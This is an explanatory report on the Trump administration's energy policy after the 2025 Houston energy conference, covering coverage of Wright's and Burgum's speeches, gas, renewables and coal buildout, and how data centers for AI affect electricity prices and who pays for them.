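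ProPublica compared the speech with Wright's Senate confirmation hearing on January 15, where he called climate change "a real issue" and said the solution was "to evolve our energy system". When Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked which energy sources he supported, he listed wind, nuclear, geothermal and hydropower, and added that if he had left out solar, "it was an oversight". In February he told a conservative conference that global efforts to expand renewables were "lunacy". Senator Alex Padilla, who had heard the testimony, called the change "deeply disappointing". Wright told both audiences that warming is real, but he changed how he spoke about wind and solar, and ProPublica's comparison is damaging on that point.

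The New Republic's *The Trump Regime's Climate "Realism" Is Even Worse Than It Sounds* (2025) disputes the word "realist", arguing that climate change costs more than preventing it in nearly every model, so ignoring those costs is "delusional". The article does not name the models, but it cites a French government plan for 4°C of warming, a level the government expects to cut the country's economic output by 13 percent. Unusually, it also blames European governments and banks, which still call climate change a threat while moving money elsewhere.

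Scientists replied in most detail after Wright turned his views into an official report. In July 2025 the Energy Department published a review by five researchers he had chosen, who argued that warming does less economic damage than is commonly believed and that US policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the climate. In September more than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting other people's research. They mainly objected to the report's account of the harm from warming, and the arithmetic on temperature is not really in dispute.

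Wright's supporters valued his moral argument more than his numbers. Bryce took his headline, "We need more energy. Lots more energy," from the passage on poverty. One of Bryce's readers ranked the speech with Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream", citing the deaths from wood smoke and the people who wash their clothes by hand.

### What happened to the climate rules

The administration carried out much of the reversal that Wright promised. A law that Trump signed in July 2025 ended tax credits for electric cars that September and cut short those for wind and solar. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the limits on car and truck emissions that were based on it. States and environmental groups sued. The rise in US emissions in 2025 accounted for more than a third of the global increase, according to the Energy Institute.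 The new policies could not have been the only cause, because a 50 percent rise in gas prices had also led power companies to burn more coal.

### What the reporters led with

Most reports on Wright's speech opened with climate. Plumer's *U.S. Energy Secretary Pledges to Reverse Focus on Climate Change* (2025), in the New York Times, described Wright's "scathing critique" of Biden's policies, which drew enthusiastic applause. Plautz and Webb's *DOE chief Chris Wright vows to reverse 'irrational' climate policies* (2025), in the trade publication E&E News, opened with the same attack. For Reuters, Gardner began with Wright's remark that global warming is a side effect of the modern world. Gardner also reported that Wright expected unlimited growth in energy demand, but did not mention AI, Wright's reason for expecting it.

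Burgum spoke two days later, and reports on his address led with public land. Gardner opened with his call for more drilling and mining and mentioned the "AI arms race" in the second-to-last paragraph. Plautz wrote about "national assets" that could help pay off the national debt, as did Bloomberg's advance story. The CNBC report on NBC Miami's site called oil companies "customers" in its headline and included Burgum's claim that losing the AI race would be an existential threat about halfway through.

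Broader stories about the conference led with AI. Webb and Plautz began their second E&E News article with a warning from energy and technology leaders that the country needs far more electricity for AI, and quoted Wright in support. Bloomberg's *Energy Bosses Shrug Off DeepSeek to Focus on Powering AI Boom* opened by contrasting gloom about oil with excitement about data centers. Semafor's *Trump's Big Oil bear hug won't help the AI race* assessed the administration's energy policy by its effect on AI.

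These ten stories are only a sample, but they suggest that AI was a major theme in coverage of the conference but a minor one in coverage of the two secretaries. Carbon Brief's digest of the opening day's news, *US energy secretary pledges to reverse focus on climate change*, also suggests this. It draws on the New York Times, CNBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, Reuters and the Washington Post, and its summary of the conference does not mention AI.

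The emphasis was fair in Wright's case, because little of his speech was about AI. His own department chose much the same emphasis. The quotations in the U.S. Department of Energy's *ICYMI* (2025), a selection of press coverage that the department published at the end of the week, concern climate, gas exports and the power grid, and none of them mentions AI.

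## How the energy industry responded, and which power plants were built

Wright and Burgum had similar plans for supplying AI with electricity. They wanted more natural gas, fewer regulations and faster permits, and they wanted coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. Most executives in Houston publicly welcomed these plans, though some worried privately about oil prices. The head of a leading power company said that relying on gas was a mistake.

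Burgum made the case for coal in his Monday interview with Bloomberg Television, not in his address. He said that because of the energy emergency, "we've got to keep every coal plant open", and that closed units should come back. Companies had retired about 770 coal units since 2000 as cheaper gas and, to a lesser extent, renewables undercut them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Considers Emergency Powers to Restart Closed Coal Plants* (2025). Coal's share of US power had fallen from more than half to about 15 percent. Laurie Williams, who runs the Sierra Club's campaign against coal, replied in the group's *Doug Burgum Wants to Bring Back Expensive, Deadly Coal Plants* that restarting closed plants would raise people's bills. Although her job is to close coal plants, she has a point, since owners rarely shut profitable ones.

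### Public praise and private worry

Ryan Lance, the chief executive of ConocoPhillips, called Wright and Burgum the best energy team the country had seen in decades, CNBC reported. Patrick Pouyanné of TotalEnergies said he was "impressed by the quality of our counterparts", and Mike Wirth of Chevron said he saw "some reality" returning to the conversation. Amin Nasser, the head of Saudi state oil company Aramco, said he felt "the winds of history in our industry's sails again", Semafor reported. Wirth also asked on stage for more stable policy.

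Javier Blas heard something different in private. On the Center on Global Energy Policy podcast, he said that a senior American oil executive had thought of Wright as "our guy" but realized in Houston that he was "Trump's guy". The executive feared that Wright would accept oil at $50 a barrel, and the resulting bankruptcies, because the president wanted cheap gasoline. US crude was then trading at about $66. Wright had said that deregulation would let producers cope with $50, but Blas heard no executive agree. Ben Geman had similar conversations, especially about tariffs, which could raise companies' costs and weaken demand for oil. One company representative told him that Trump was "his own staffer" on tariffs, so lobbying Wright might achieve little.

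Chevron and ConocoPhillips expected US oil output to level off in the coming years even without a price collapse. Chevron's Wirth said that at some point a company should generate more cash "rather than just more barrels". Easier access to federal land does little to change that priority.

Oil generates less than 1 percent of US electricity, so none of this affects data centers directly. But much of the gas from West Texas oilfields is a by-product of oil production, so if low prices stop the drilling, that gas stays in the ground too.

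### Ketchum's objection

John Ketchum of NextEra disagreed with Wright within hours of the opening speech. He told Semafor that renewables with batteries were the cheapest, fastest and easiest way to supply data centers. Webb and Plautz reported him as saying that the country had built 175 GW of renewables in the past five years and only 13 GW of gas. A new gas plant would take about five years to bring online. A NextEra subsidiary had opened one in Fort Lauderdale in 2022 for about $785 per kilowatt, and he said the same plant would now cost $2,400 per kilowatt.

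His capacity figures flatter renewables, because a gas plant can run for far more of the year. Suppose that the renewables, a mix of wind and solar, have a capacity factor of 28 percent and the gas plants one of 60 percent:

- **Renewables:** 175 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.28 = 429 TWh a year
- **Gas:** 13 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 = 68 TWh a year

The advantage is 13 to 1 in capacity but about 6 to 1 in electricity generated. If the gas plants ran at 90 percent of capacity, it would still be about 4 to 1.

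The rise in construction costs also makes electricity more expensive to produce. If a plant's owner has to pay lenders and shareholders 10 percent of the building cost each year, the extra $1,615 per kilowatt adds about $162 a year. Each kilowatt of capacity produces 5,256 kilowatt-hours a year at a 60 percent capacity factor, so this adds $31 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, excluding fuel.

In January 2025, Chevron announced a venture with the investment firm Engine No. 1 to build gas plants for data centers, possibly with no connection to the grid. Austin Knight, a Chevron vice president, told Semafor's audience that with some advance planning, a company that controls its own gas supply can compete with renewables on speed and cost. Wirth argued that intermittent power had already made the grid less reliable.

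Data centers need power around the clock, and annual totals don't show how hard that is to supply with solar alone. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW needs about 4 GW of solar panels at a capacity factor of 25 percent. It also needs 14 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more for a run of cloudy days. Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026) reports that the United States had just over 200 GWh of storage in late 2026. The data center would need 7 percent of that. In practice, most data centers share a grid with gas plants, which run when the sun is down.

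Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said technology companies had insisted on renewables for new data centers four years earlier and had preferred them two years earlier. "Today they care about power," he said. Amazon, for example, now plans to be the main user of a proposed 7.6 GW gas plant in Texas, despite its promise of net-zero emissions by 2040, as Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar* notes.

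All these speakers had business interests or backgrounds in energy that could bias their views. Chevron produces gas, Wright made his career in fracking, and BlackRock invests in energy of every kind. NextEra is the country's leading wind and solar developer, but it also builds and runs gas plants. That makes Ketchum's complaint about the cost of gas plants more credible than it would be from a company that sells only solar panels.

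### What companies have built since

Developers added 53 GW of large power plants and batteries in 2025, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The total of about 60 GW given earlier is probably higher because it includes rooftop solar. Developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026. The table also includes Inside Climate News' figures for the first half of 2026 and a 2025 gas figure, net of closures, from Electrek (2026).

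| Source | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Added January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27.2 GW | 43.4 GW | 11.5 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | 24 GW | 8.2 GW |
| Wind | under 5.9 GW | 11.8 GW | 5.5 GW (onshore) |
| Gas | 5.7 GW (net) | 6.3 GW | 2.7 GW |

Solar and batteries made up 80 percent of the 2025 additions. Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026) reports that the battery fleet reached 55.7 GW in September 2026, nearly 50 percent more than a year earlier. In the first seven months of 2026, output from large solar plants rose 22 percent and from gas plants 1.8 percent, while coal output fell 10.2 percent, according to Lewis (2026), in *EIA*. Gas supplies about 40 percent of US power and large solar plants 7 percent, but solar still added about twice as much electricity as gas.

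So Ketchum was right about speed, but the result is less impressive than it looks. Developers may have brought some projects forward to keep their tax credits, which required them to start construction by July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027. And the 3.65 GW SunZia wind project in New Mexico, one of the year's biggest additions, had been in development for about a decade.

Gas is also catching up among projects not yet finished. Taylor and Reolfi (2026) find in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, written for the Environmental Defense Fund, that planned gas plants would produce about as much electricity as planned wind and solar once capacity factors are taken into account. Developers canceled 4.7 percent of planned clean power in 2025, compared with 2.9 percent of planned fossil power. The administration contributed to this. It had promised faster permits but blocked them for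 clean power projects on federal land, including what would have been the country's largest solar farm.

### The wait for gas turbines

Companies that want gas plants have to wait for the turbines. By August 2026, the three main manufacturers had backlogs of 116 GW (GE Vernova), 69 GW (Siemens Energy) and 35 GW (Mitsubishi), according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that the world's factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. The combined backlog therefore equals more than three years of world production.

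Reports differ on how long buyers must wait for a gas turbine. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Argus, 2026), but another executive told S&P Global that it was fully booked only until fiscal 2028. Either way, a company that ordered a turbine on the day Wright spoke would probably still be waiting for it.

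Ketchum's $2,400 per kilowatt also looks reasonable. Reported costs are routinely $2,000 or more for plants due in 2030 or 2031, but $1,116 to $1,427 for those due sooner, according to a study that Latitude Media describes. A Bloomberg analysis, summarized in Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, puts new plants at nearly $2,800. The Institute for Energy Research, a think tank that favors fossil fuels, points out that the EIA's April 2025 outlook still assumed less than $1,000. That figure now looks out of date. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027, about $400 more than in 2019. This rise is roughly a quarter of the increase that Ketchum described, and labor and construction presumably account for much of the rest.

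His claim that renewables with batteries are the *cheapest* supply is less well supported. The financial firm Lazard compares the unsubsidized lifetime cost of new plants per megawatt-hour. In its 2026 edition, solar starts at $40, wind at $37 and efficient gas plants at $51. With batteries, solar starts at $61 and wind at $49, according to PV Tech's *Renewables still offer cheapest LCOE in the US as all prices rise*. At the low end, gas is therefore cheaper than solar with storage. The average gas plant costs $90, up from $78 a year earlier, according to Gas Outlook (2026). The batteries in such comparisons usually hold about four hours of power, which is too little to run a data center all night.

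### Emergency orders for coal

Burgum's coal plan became policy in May 2025. Eight days before the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close, Wright used emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to keep it open. Such orders expire after 90 days, but he has renewed this one and issued others, including one for plants in Indiana in June 2026. His department also offered $625 million to keep coal plants running or reopen closed ones, according to *Fact-checking Chris Wright on energy* (Dabbs and Marshall, 2025).

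Consumers Energy put the net cost of running its Campbell plant under the orders at $80 million by the end of September 2025, or about $600,000 a day, which electricity customers across much of the Midwest have to cover. In return, the plant is available at peak demand, which helps while turbines are scarce. Taylor and Reolfi find that less than 1 GW of coal capacity retired in 2025, the least since 2009. Electrek reports a net fall of 4.4 GW, perhaps because plants that switch to gas no longer count as coal but have not retired. Coal plants produced less electricity in 2026 even though more of them stayed open, so the orders have done more to preserve spare capacity than to supply data centers.

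### Electricity prices under Biden

In Houston, Wright blamed Biden's policies for a rise of more than 20 percent in electricity prices while demand grew by only about 2 percent. The price figure is right. Households paid about 13.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 16.5 cents in 2024, an increase of 25 percent, according to the EIA. But consumer prices overall rose 21 percent, so electricity became only about 3 percent more expensive in real terms. The demand figure depends on the starting year. Sales grew by more than 5 percent from 2020, when the pandemic had depressed them.

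Wright also said that wind and solar raise prices, and some policies that support them do. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that state requirements to buy renewable power had raised rates in some states, as had generous payments for rooftop solar in places such as California. They found no such effect from large wind and solar plants that companies built because of market conditions. Dabbs and Marshall report that the four states that produce the most wind and solar power have some of the lowest electricity prices, although windy states often have cheap gas and land. Federal subsidies also move some of the cost from electricity bills to taxes.

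The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas credited solar and batteries with getting the Texas grid through the hot summer of 2024 without close calls and at lower prices. The solar industry's trade group links solar and storage to a 42 percent fall in Texas wholesale prices between the summers of 2021 and 2026, according to Joule Post. But wholesale prices also follow the price of gas, and the group cites these figures in lobbying for a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November. The group does agree with Wright and Burgum on faster permits.

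### Gas for export or for power plants

Wright acknowledged a conflict in his plan. LNG exporters and power companies compete for the same gas, so the price rises for both if production does not keep up. At his press conference, he said that LNG exports and demand for gas from power plants would both "grow rapidly", and that raising costs for Americans to export more would be "an unacceptable outcome". His solution was more drilling and pipelines, which he trusted the market to supply.

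An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, so each extra dollar per million Btu adds about $7 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. Gas averaged roughly $2.20 per million Btu in 2024 and rose 50 percent in 2025, which added nearly $8 per megawatt-hour. Because gas plants often set the price in wholesale markets, customers can end up paying that increase on power from other plants too. Production did not keep gas as cheap as Wright had hoped, partly because of cold weather and partly because LNG exports grew by about a quarter that year. Much of that export growth would also have happened under Biden, since companies had already started building the terminals.

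By October 2025, electricity prices had risen more than 6 percent in a year, about twice as fast as prices in general. The consultancy Rhodium Group, which had forecast falling bills before Trump took office, told Dabbs and Marshall that it now expected them to rise 3 to 6 percent a year through 2030. It blamed growing demand, the loss of renewable tax credits and deregulation.

### Who pays for data centers

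As prices rose, Wright began to argue that data centers would bring them down. In January 2026 he said that growth in demand "is actually the way to drive down the price". By July he was calling data centers "the greatest tool we have right now to stop the rise of electricity prices" (Common Dreams, *Contrary to Evidence, Trump Energy Secretary Says Data Centers Are Best Tool*, 2026). In the autumn he called them a "massive force" for lower prices (McDonald, *Data Centers and Electricity Prices*, 2026). Kyrylenko, who shares Wright's view of green energy policies, still found the claim "bewildering" (*Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down*, 2026).

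There is a sound argument behind it, though. Much of what customers pay covers the grid, which costs about the same however much power flows through it. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh. Each megawatt-hour then covers $100 of those costs. If a data center buys another 2 TWh and the grid has room for it, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour drops to $83. If serving the data center requires $300 million a year of new plants and lines, and all customers share that cost, it rises to $108. The break-even point is $200 million a year. Whether Wright is right depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for additions to it.

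Until recently, many grids had spare capacity. A study by the Institute for Energy Research found that electricity prices rose 15.9 percent from 2021 to 2025 in states with fast-growing electricity sales and 28.5 percent in states with slow growth, The Washington Stand reports. Consumer prices rose about 19 percent over the same period, so power in the fast-growing states became slightly cheaper in real terms. Cheap power also attracts data centers, which may explain part of the difference. *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that large new customers in North Dakota used surplus wind power, and rates fell.

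PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from Virginia to Illinois, had no such spare capacity. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. Its July 2026 auction added $6.3 billion to costs for 2028–29, or about $94 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses will pay part of that. PJM said data centers were the main cause of the growth in demand behind the increase. A study for the utilities' trade group found that data centers had already raised rates in PJM, but nowhere else. Burgum was therefore wrong when he told Fox News in February that "no one's electric bill has gone up because of a data center". Analysts expect the problem to spread as spare capacity runs out. The consulting firm ICF projects that monthly bills could rise 15 to 40 percent by 2030, according to *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (2026), an Associated Press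 story.

The administration's main answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and others promised in March 2026 that households would not pay for their data centers. By July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had joined. Under the pledge, the data center in the example above would pay the $300 million itself. But the pledge is not binding, and a consumer advocate told the Associated Press that some of the same companies were opposing a California bill that would hold them to it. A House committee has approved a bill that would turn part of the pledge into law.

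At Wright's request, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees on June 18, 2026, to justify or change their rules for connecting data centers and other large customers, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The order could speed up connections and limit how much of the cost falls on other customers. It does not determine household bills, because state regulators decide how utilities divide most of their costs among customers. Plautz and Marshall report that more than 60 special rates for very large customers already exist or are under discussion.

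Many voters were not reassured, and on November 3, 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a state where electricity rates had fallen as demand grew. Opponents cited electricity bills, water and air pollution. A town that keeps a data center out protects its own water but may save little on electricity, because in a region like PJM's, a data center several counties away can also raise the town's bills.
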